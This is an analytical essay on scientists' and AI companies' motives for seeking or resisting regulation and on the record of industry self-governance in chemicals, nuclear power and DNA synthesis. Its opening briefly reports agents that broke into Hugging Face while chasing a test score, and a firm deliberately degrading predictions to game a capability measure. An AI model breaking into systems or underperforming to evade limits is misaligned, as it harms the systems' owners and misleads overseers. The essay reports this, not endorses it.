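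Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures, but he thought perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could, for instance, deliberately make its model's predictions a little worse without making it much less useful. He offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure.

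Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and such behaviour could become more common if the limit encouraged companies to train models harder for high scores.

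## Which explanations fit the cases

The employees who asked for government help in July 2026 said that rivalry kept their companies from slowing down on their own. Biologists in 1977 pointed to new evidence about risk, and OpenAI in 2024 said it preferred federal law. In hindsight, it is easy to make almost any reason fit almost any case, so it helps to work out first what each explanation would rule out.

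Differences in what people fear fit the cases best, and explain much of the disagreement about whether to have controls at all. Belief in professional autonomy helps explain why academic scientists fought particular laws, and competition explains much of what AI companies and their staff have asked for. Pre-emption fits companies better than individual scientists, and doubts about regulators' competence explain surprisingly little.

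The five explanations make these predictions:

- If scientists distrust regulators' competence, they should support a law when the regulator is technically able to apply it.
- If they care about professional autonomy, they should resist control of research but not of products or materials.
- If they are under competitive pressure, they should oppose rules that bind only their own side and support rules that bind their rivals.
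- If they have differing threat models, the preference gap should shrink when we compare the same individuals' fears and preferences.
- If they are trying to pre-empt a law, voluntary rules should appear when a law threatens and weaken when the threat passes.

In the table, "silent" means the explanation gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. The marks are judgements, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

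| What happened | Distrust of competence | Autonomy | Competition | Threat models | Pre-emption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1946: atomic scientists fought the May–Johnson bill and backed McMahon's | Silent | Supporting | Silent | Supporting | Contrary |
| 1977: biologists fought Kennedy's bill but found Rogers's mostly acceptable | Supporting | Supporting | Silent | Silent | Supporting |
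| 2014: scientists split over experiments on dangerous viruses | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supporting | Silent |
| 2024: AI scientists and companies split over SB 1047 | Supporting | Silent | Contrary | Supporting | Supporting |
| July 2026: AI company staff asked for government help | Contrary | Contrary | Supporting | Silent | Contrary |

### Distrust of regulators

The biologists of 1977 wanted oversight left to the health department, whose scientists already wrote and revised the safety rules. This fits the prediction only loosely, because Kennedy's commission would hardly have been ignorant. Five of its 11 members would have been biologists, and it could have hired more. Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 fits better. The company did not trust officials to prescribe safety practices so early, and it viewed SB 1047 more favourably after Wiener dropped the planned agency.

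Both 1945 bills would have created commissions that could call on the same experts. The Army clearly knew how to build a bomb, but the scientists who fought one bill and backed the other distrusted its aims. Such distrust is a real motive, but it is hard to test for, because nearly anyone who opposes a law can be said to distrust the people who would enforce it.

The July 2026 statement is the clearest evidence against the explanation. In the two months before it, the Trump administration restricted AI models with few rules or public explanations. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that in February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a letter urging their leaders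 to stand together against the Pentagon's demands. Some signers of each letter were anonymous, so the number who signed both is unknown. But staff at companies with good reasons to distrust this government asked it for help with a different task.

They also said that the tools for slowing AI did not exist yet, so they asked without waiting for a competent regulator to appear. Supporting "an international effort" is a much smaller step than regulating, so the statement counts only against the idea that distrust stops people from turning to the government at all. The experts in Pew's survey likewise leaned towards more regulation despite their low confidence in the government.

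People who would rather have a law may still ask for voluntary rules. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies in 2024 to promise not to silence criticism about risks. In their letter, quoted by The Hill, they explained that employees had to hold the companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight".

### Polanyi's republic of science

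The classic defence of professional autonomy is *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), in which Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers have to finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few will fit together, and a group directed by one person can be no cleverer than that person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as somebody else fits a piece. Scientists do the same by reading each other's results and choosing their own problems.

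Polanyi thought scientists' freedom should have limits, and that scientists control each other strictly through appointments, grants and the refereeing of papers. No one understands more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to her own, and these overlaps keep standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine. He thought outsiders could not take part because they did not know enough.

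He also argued that nobody can steer research towards useful results, since nobody can foresee them. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one.

Polanyi's argument has serious gaps when used against safety rules. He was explaining how to get the most scientific progress, and a rule against making a particular virus does not require anyone to predict discoveries. He lists three standards by which scientists judge work: plausibility, scientific value and originality. Danger is not among them, so a sound and surprising paper on how to make bird flu spread between mammals could score highly on all three. His story about relativity also weakens the case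 against rules. If two such clever men could not foresee the bomb in January 1945, scientists cannot promise to foresee the harms of their work either.

Polanyi's opponents were British scientists who wanted the state to direct research towards public welfare. They thought it wrong for individuals following their own interests to run something that affected everybody. Polanyi answered that their movement had failed. After the war, for example, the Royal Society had tried to list neglected subjects that universities should support, and he found the chemistry list vague and trivial. This is decent evidence against central planning of research, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders should be able to forbid an experiment. Polanyi acknowledged that his ideal "offers no part to the popular will". His friendship with the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek may explain why the ideal appealed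 to him, though that does not make it wrong.

The theory does much better as a description of how academic scientists behave. The atomic scientists accepted state ownership of plutonium but fought controls on research and information. In 1977 the biologists objected more to giving outsiders a majority than to the precautions. Polanyi thought it did not matter whether research money came from the state, as long as scientific opinion decided who received it. Similarly, the biologists would obey a public agency's safety rules if their own colleagues largely made its decisions.

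The theory cannot explain why scientists split over the virus experiments in 2014. Many of those who wanted to curtail the experiments worked in neighbouring fields such as epidemiology, and Polanyi would have expected people in those fields to judge the work. Both sides also wanted experts to meet and discuss it. SB 1047 is also a poor test of the theory, because it combined controls on training a model with controls on releasing it.

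In July 2026, however, researchers asked for outside help to slow down research itself, which a believer in professional autonomy should oppose. A defender of Polanyi could answer that he explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories, but then his theory does not cover the companies that build the most powerful AI.

### Rules that bind rivals

Three cases fit the prediction about competition. In 1939 Joliot refused to withhold his results unless every laboratory did, and the 2026 signers wanted a way for the whole field to slow down together. The third case is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz summarises an argument that it became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

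Companies can also gain from a strict rule if it hurts their rivals more. In the magazine *Regulation* (2003), the economist Thomas Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Governments took this as a sign that replacing CFCs would be cheaper than they had thought, and in 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont led in developing the substitutes, so it gained more than any other company.

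An AI company could do something similar. Willison notes that Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" in the summer of 2026. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, so a ban on distilling other companies' models mostly restrains companies that are behind. Anthropic may also sincerely fear that copies will lack its safeguards.

SB 1047 fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although it would have put the same duties on their main American competitors, so fear of losing to each other cannot explain their opposition. Fear of losing to China could, since a Chinese company might have avoided California, but OpenAI emphasized China much less in its letter against the bill than it did the following year. The cost of complying seems a more likely commercial motive.

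Competition also gives no reason to prefer one of the two bills of 1945, or one of the two main bills of 1977, over the other, because both bills in each pair would have bound much the same people. And many atomic scientists wanted their own country to give up its monopoly on the bomb, which they would be unlikely to want if they were trying to protect its lead.

### Comparing the same people's fears and preferences

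Szilard's case shows most clearly how a change in the threat a scientist fears can change the rules he wants. He turned against secrecy when his main fear shifted from a German bomb to an arms race, although his temperament and liking for independence presumably stayed the same.

Comparisons between people give a similar result. In 2014 and in the dispute over SB 1047, scientists who thought a catastrophe more likely generally wanted more control. In these cases, scientists seemed to fear a catastrophe yet oppose control largely because people with different views were treated as one group.

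But most of this evidence is about how likely people think a catastrophe is, and less of it is about how they think one would happen. Some of the signers of 2026 differed on how it would happen. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway chain reaction, Axios reported in July. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Someone with Gao's worry might welcome a powerful national authority over AI, while someone with Zhao's might see it as part of the danger.

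Even people who share a fear disagree about regulation. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed about the danger of automated AI research but disagreed about red lines, and many of the frightened respondents in the 2022 survey almost certainly opposed regulation. Some may have doubted that a law would work, and others may have cared about who would apply the rules, as the biologists did in 1977.

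### How voluntary rules can prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, offer an economic model of pre-emption. They treat the public as if it were a new firm thinking of entering a market, except that the market is politics. The model works in four steps:

1. A law would benefit the public, but organising a campaign to get one is costly.
2. The public campaigns only if it expects to gain more than the campaign costs.
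3. The industry moves first, and can adopt some precautions voluntarily. These reduce how much a law would add.
4. The industry adopts just enough precautions to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose a law would bring precautions worth 100 to the public and cost the industry 80, and a campaign for it would cost the public 30. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70, while the industry pays 80. But if the industry voluntarily adopts precautions worth 70, a law would add only 30, which is what the campaign would cost. The public then stays out of politics and still has 70. If the industry's costs rise in proportion to the precautions, it pays 56 instead of 80. The industry keeps the public out of politics by treating it better, whereas an established firm usually keeps a newcomer out by making the market less attractive to it.

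The harder it is to organise a campaign for regulation, the fewer precautions the industry must offer to prevent one. If the campaign would cost 60, precautions worth 40 are enough, and if it would cost more than 100, the industry need not do anything. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when membership grew. The measure is imperfect, because people who join such groups may also boycott polluters.

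After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry created a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care, partly to forestall government intervention. Lyon thinks the public is unlikely to lose from such programmes, because the public saves the cost of a campaign and can still start one if the industry does too little.

That reassurance is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because it assumes that the public can see how good the precautions are and will have time to act if they fail. Voluntary promises are also easier to abandon than equipment. An AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework, whereas a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it.

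The timing in AI partly fits the model. Companies made their main promises in 2023 and 2024, while governments were considering new laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in the spring of 2025 or shortly before, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. But in February 2026, when California had already made safety frameworks enforceable, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The threat of a law had not gone away, and the company blamed its competitors for the change.

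Lyon also distinguishes industry schemes from voluntary programmes that governments sponsor. In the United States, officials tend to create government-sponsored programmes when they cannot get anything stronger. In 1993, for instance, the Clinton administration gave up a proposed energy tax and turned to voluntary programmes on climate change. The AI commitments of 2023 and the accord of September 2026 were both arrangements with the White House, so they may reflect what politicians could or would do more than what companies feared. Lyon warns that such programmes can do harm, because an industry that expects a mild programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill.

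The model fits scientists less well. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, after the bills in Congress had failed, but it also had new evidence that the experiments were safer than people had feared. In 1945 the atomic scientists responded to a threatening bill by asking for a different law. The signers of 2026 promised no new precautions in return for avoiding regulation.

### The certainty trough

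In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. His work on missile guidance suggested that the people who make a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they see its problems every day. People one step removed, who use or manage it and are committed to it, are much more confident. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a different technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology's making, the confident group in the middle forms a trough.

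For example, an engineer who tests a guidance system remembers the results she could not explain, while an officer who plans with the missile sees only the official figure for its accuracy. If this is typical, we should listen more to the engineer than to the officer, and more to an AI company's researchers than to the executives who sell their work.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey of AI researchers supports this idea, but they did not measure how close each person was to building the technology, and their sample was mostly academic. Field and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture in which talking about an "intelligence explosion",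 a runaway process of AI building better AI, could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees noted that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors.

This doesn't quite refute MacKenzie, because a company researcher could be very confident that a technology will become powerful but have little confidence that it will be safe. The virologists of 2014 are harder to reconcile with MacKenzie's explanation. Fouchier worked directly with the viruses and was far more confident of their safety than epidemiologists who did not. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a similar problem in climate science, where model builders are sometimes worse than some users at noticing the models' flaws. She also found it hard to tell producers from users.

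Closeness to the work is therefore a poor general guide to whose fears should count, because it gives people knowledge only of particular things. Fouchier knew his laboratory's safeguards better than Lipsitch did, but Lipsitch was better placed to judge what would happen if they failed. An AI researcher may know how a model behaves in tests but have no special insight into how criminals would use it. None of these people has expertise in how much risk everybody else should accept, and Polanyi's case for excluding the public is weakest on that question.

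### Sincere and self-interested readings

People sometimes give the reasons that sound best. Joliot wrote that he had only two reasons for publishing in 1939, but his colleagues later remembered several more. People's actions don't establish their motives either, because different motives often lead to the same act. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible reasons for a firm to cut pollution voluntarily. It may want to discourage a campaign for stricter standards, encourage stricter standards that would hurt its rivals, or avoid lawsuits, boycotts or inspections.

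Some acts are better evidence of a biologist's motives than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of sincere biologists and 90% of purely self-interested ones would have opposed Kennedy's bill. If an observer who thought the two motives equally likely saw a biologist oppose it, he should raise the chance of self-interest only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose that 50% of sincere biologists but only 10% of self-interested ones would have asked for a pause in their own experiments. If an observer with the same starting view saw a biologist do this, he should raise the chance that she is sincere from 50% to 83%.

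By this standard, the biologists' alarm in 1974 is good evidence that they were sincere then, but their opposition in 1977 is weak evidence for or against their sincerity. The charitable explanation, that they had learned more about the risk, is weaker because some of the evidence arrived only after the lobbying began. The unflattering explanation, that they were protecting their work and investments, does not account for the earlier alarm. Both could be true of the same person at different times, since the biologists had much more to lose by 1977.

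People who ask for regulation deserve the same suspicion. Altman's call for licences in 2023 might have been sincere, but licences could also have kept out smaller competitors. An executive risked little by signing the statement of July 2026, because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An academic gives up nothing by supporting restrictions on experiments she would never do herself. The employees who endorsed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes took a bigger risk, so their support is better evidence of what they believed.

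Someone with a selfish motive can still be right about a rule. DuPont profited from the end of CFCs, but Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition.

The choice of cases is another weakness. These episodes are famous because scientists raised an alarm in public and then argued about what to do. Historians have much less to write about in fields where researchers quietly accepted a law or ignored a danger. Researchers also return to the same few stories. Hatz, for example, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Five famous cases can show that an explanation is sometimes wrong, but not how common each motive is among scientists.

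The cases may also resemble one another partly because people copied what they believed earlier scientists had done. The scientists who wanted to curtail virus experiments in 2014 asked for a new Asilomar, and Zhao had the Manhattan Project in mind when he signed in 2026.

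## How well self-governance has worked

Recombinant DNA has caused no known public-health disaster. The scientists who asked for a new Asilomar in 2014 assumed that the original had worked, and Baskin and colleagues credit the people behind the first NIH guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation. But a safe record is weak evidence that the rules worked if nobody knows how dangerous the research was.

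Better evidence comes from industries where someone has measured the results or can inspect the work. Voluntary rules without penalties worked poorly in the chemical industry. Voluntary rules seem to have worked much better in nuclear power, where insurers and a public regulator back them. Small groups of scientists have also kept to voluntary pauses, though usually not for long.

### What the absence of a disaster can show

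The safety record of recombinant DNA research has at least three possible explanations. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. Biologists may also have taken effective precautions because NIH could cut off their grants, in which case much of the credit belongs to that funding condition.

Suppose an observer thinks three possibilities equally likely, with invented numbers for the chance of a disaster over 50 years:

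| | Chance of a disaster | Her belief before | Her belief after 50 safe years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real danger, and the rules worked | 2% | 33% | 35% |
| Real danger, and the rules did nothing | 20% | 33% | 29% |
| Hardly any danger | 0.1% | 33% | 36% |

Half a century of safety has barely changed her mind. She also can't tell from it whether biologists obeyed the rules out of conscience or for the money, because obedience prevents the same accidents either way.

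NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and laboratories then did more work with fewer precautions. If the rules had been preventing serious accidents, such accidents should have become more common. No known disaster followed, which suggests that most of the experiments were fairly safe all along. This is weaker evidence about the experiments that NIH continued to restrict.

A historian could test whether the threat of losing grants made university laboratories follow the rules by comparing their safety records with those of companies that took no federal money and worked in towns without an ordinance. If the companies were just as careful, that threat was probably not the main reason for compliance. A university laboratory in San Francisco broke the rules in 1977 by using an uncertified plasmid, but one incident is not enough evidence for the comparison.

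Near-misses are also useful because they happen often enough to be counted. The Union of Concerned Scientists listed 14 of them at 13 American nuclear plants in 2010, a year without a serious reactor accident. A higher count does not necessarily mean worse safety, since an organisation that looks harder for its mistakes will find more of them.

The claim that secrecy about fission succeeded has the same weakness. Maurer calls the secrecy a "much more spectacular success" than Asilomar, and thinks the withheld results largely explain why Germany never built a working reactor. This overstates their effect, since the German army rejected graphite even after learning about the impurities in Bothe's graphite sample. Hatz summarises a more cautious study by Grace, which found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, although they probably helped bring about the later censorship.

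### Responsible Care

Pollution is easier to study than catastrophe because it happens every day and American law requires factories to report it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used those reports to test Responsible Care, the programme the chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster.

The industry's main trade association adopted the programme in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with an unfavourable view of the industry had risen from 40% to 58%. Members had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks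 and had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. The method had four steps:

1. Weight each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
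2. Estimate how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year.
3. Score each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and combine the scores for each firm.
4. Compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others of their size and type. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

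The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care made faster progress, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to them, while members continued at about their old pace. Anyone who looked only at the industry's total emissions could easily have concluded that the program was a success.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start than they really were. The statistical models also account for only a small part of the differences in how fast firms improved.

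For catastrophic risks, a bigger problem is that the study measured routine pollution, although the programme was a response to the Bhopal accident. King and Lenox left accidents out because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm. Responsible Care could therefore have made another such accident less likely without affecting the results. The study is much better evidence about whether companies keep vague promises that nobody enforces than about whether self-governance prevents catastrophes.

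King and Lenox suggest that the programme was weak partly because its members were protecting a shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, so they have a direct reason to restrain each other. But a chemical company suffers from another company's pollution mainly when the public blames them both, and a trade association can deal with that by improving the industry's image without reducing the pollution.

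By 2002 the industry had made the programme stricter, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring about the improvements. If he is right, the improvements depended partly on regulation, because the study was possible only after a law had forced companies to disclose their emissions.

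### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, on the recommendation of a presidential panel. The institute sends inspectors, many of them experienced operators, to every plant. It has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

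INPO has much more power over its members than the chemical association had. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute. These payments, which the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants) calls retrospective premiums, give each utility a financial reason to care about safety at other utilities' plants. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and despises the NRC, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

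The NRC can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a member with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also noted that it had few members, and that government regulation limited the competition between them.

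Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Crediting INPO for this record again means inferring success from an absence of accidents. If such accidents would have happened once every 20 years on average without INPO, there was still about a 10% chance of seeing none in the 47 years since Three Mile Island. If they would have happened once every 50 years, the chance was nearly 40%.

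INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from the government's. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If the regulator was that slow, INPO may deserve more of the credit, or the industry may have been lucky.

In April, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several companies planning new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join INPO. Only one of nine had joined, according to Developments Today's *Safety concerns grow around nuclear startups*. The federal government has also told the NRC to rewrite its rules to speed up licensing, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that this must not weaken public confidence in independent oversight. INPO could find it harder to discipline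 its members if newcomers stay out and the regulator backing it becomes less demanding.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

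### A government department that regulates itself

Public bodies can also be poor judges of their own work. Most of the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so for decades the department and its predecessors set targets for making bomb material and also decided how safely to make it. In 1989 FBI agents raided the department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The contractor that ran the plant pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992. Congress had created an outside safety board in 1988, but it can only recommend changes to the department.

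The department's particle collider raises the same conflict of interest, although nobody has shown that it did any harm. A report commissioned by the laboratory said its estimates left "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson points out that by 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the machine and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. The main law for suing the government for negligence does not help, because it excludes agencies' discretionary decisions and provides compensation only after the damage.

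### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make artificial DNA have come closer to governing a catastrophic risk themselves. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early account of the industry in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counted about 50 companies that made gene-length DNA to order, mostly in the United States, Germany and China. To keep dangerous genes from terrorists, a company can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

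In 2009 a German trade association and some American companies disagreed about how thorough these checks should be. The German plan required a biologist with a doctorate to spend up to two hours on some orders, while the American plan relied on cheaper software. After AstraZeneca backed self-regulation, Maurer reports, the German standard and a nearly identical American one spread across the world within three months. Then the US government issued less strict voluntary guidelines. Many executives concluded they were already doing more than enough, and work on stricter standards largely stopped.

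Most of the gene-length DNA on the market now comes from large suppliers that screen orders, but the system has known gaps. A customer can go to a company that does not screen, split an order between several companies, order pieces too short to trigger a check, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Outsiders also have trouble telling how carefully a company screens.

These gaps matter more than similar gaps in a pollution scheme, where stopping 90% of the pollution would remove 90% of the harm. Even if companies with 90% of DNA sales screened every order perfectly, a determined terrorist could still buy from the others. Screening would make an attack harder and give the police more chances to notice it, but would reduce the risk by much less than 90%. A safety agreement between most AI companies would have the same weakness if a single reckless company could cause a catastrophe.

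### When binding rules have disappointed

Governments have also imposed rules on research that caused considerable trouble for an uncertain gain in safety. The Manhattan Project's secrecy was compulsory and far stricter than Breit's voluntary system, but Soviet spies still got in. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from this that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project even if its security were as tight as at Los Alamos. The secrecy may have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, but it did not prevent it.

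Rules can also push research elsewhere without stopping it. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research. The field continued, but American scientists and officials largely lost their say in its rules until the government relaxed the policy, according to BRINK News' *Synthetic Biology*. The restriction was a funding condition with a moral purpose, so it is evidence that rules can displace research, not that a safety rule failed. The 2025 suspensions, which halted tuberculosis research, better illustrate the harm a badly drafted safety rule can do.

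Regulation has flaws too, such as the NRC's long-unresolved safety issues. These flaws don't make voluntary rules any better, but they are a reason to compare those rules with the laws that governments actually write and enforce rather than with an ideal law.

### What makes voluntary restraint last

Maurer's book offers a partial theory of when companies keep their promises. He draws on the economist Carl Shapiro, who found that a voluntary standard can survive if customers discover cheating at once, or if a good reputation is worth more over time than the profit from cheating.

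Suppose a trusted company earns 5 more a year than an untrusted one. If it values money a year from now at about 10% less than money today, its reputation is worth 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50, and it would break its promises only to gain more than that. If it instead expects a race for the market to end in three years, after which its reputation will no longer matter, it counts only three years of extra earnings, worth about 12. An AI company that expects a decisive breakthrough soon therefore has much less reason to protect its reputation.

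Maurer thinks rules are enforced better when the enforcers would themselves lose from a violation. Fire insurers required certificates from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, so the laboratory could not approve dangerous products without alienating the insurers. INPO and the DNA companies fit this pattern well, because utilities share the cost of accidents and large drug companies feared a public backlash. The chemical association had no such enforcer, and antitrust law also limited how far it could punish its members.

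The theory helps less with academics, who have no large customer to please. Maurer advised two groups of biologists who tried to agree on common rules. In one group, three dissenters out of more than 80 people blocked a vote, and in the other, a single dissenter held out against almost 200. Physicists in 1940 had the unusual advantage of a single dominant journal, whose editor could stay out of his colleagues' quarrels.

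Six conditions seem to help restraint last. The table gives scores, based on judgement, on each condition for two attempts to keep fission research secret, the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, and AI companies' safety promises.

| Condition | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | AI, 2023–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few actors | Yes, but in four countries | Yes | Yes | Partly |
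| Others can see a breach | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Shared sanction | No | Partly, through journals | Partly, through funders | No |
| Short or defined period | No | Partly, until the war ended | Yes | No |
| Low commercial stakes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Credible law in reserve | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Outcome** | Collapsed in two months | Held until government secrecy | Held for seven months | Several promises weakened |

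Self-governance can fail even when few actors are involved, as in 1939, when one refusal in Paris ended the attempt. It can also last well beyond a short period. INPO has lasted for 47 years in an industry with a great deal of money at stake. Strong sanctions seem to make up for the lack of an end date. Without them, restraint has held mainly when it was brief and required little sacrifice, as with the influenza researchers' pause of 2012, which carried no formal penalty.

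This pattern comes from a handful of cases, too few to show how much each condition matters. King, who has studied these schemes for years, says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained."

AI companies do badly on most of the conditions, though some of these conditions could change. Evaluators who work inside the companies make breaches easier to see, as long as they can publish what they find. It is harder to judge whether government would legislate if self-governance failed. States have passed AI safety laws, but, as Abiri notes, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in May 2025. The ban did not become law, but a company could reasonably doubt that the federal government would punish it for breaking a promise.

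*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for AI companies from nuclear power and aviation. The hardest part of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to copy may be its members' shared insurance. If every AI company had to help pay for the damage a rival's model caused, the companies would have a strong reason to inspect each other. That could work for a cyberattack that cost a few billion dollars. But like the penalties Anthropic proposed in 2024, it would do little to deter a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay.
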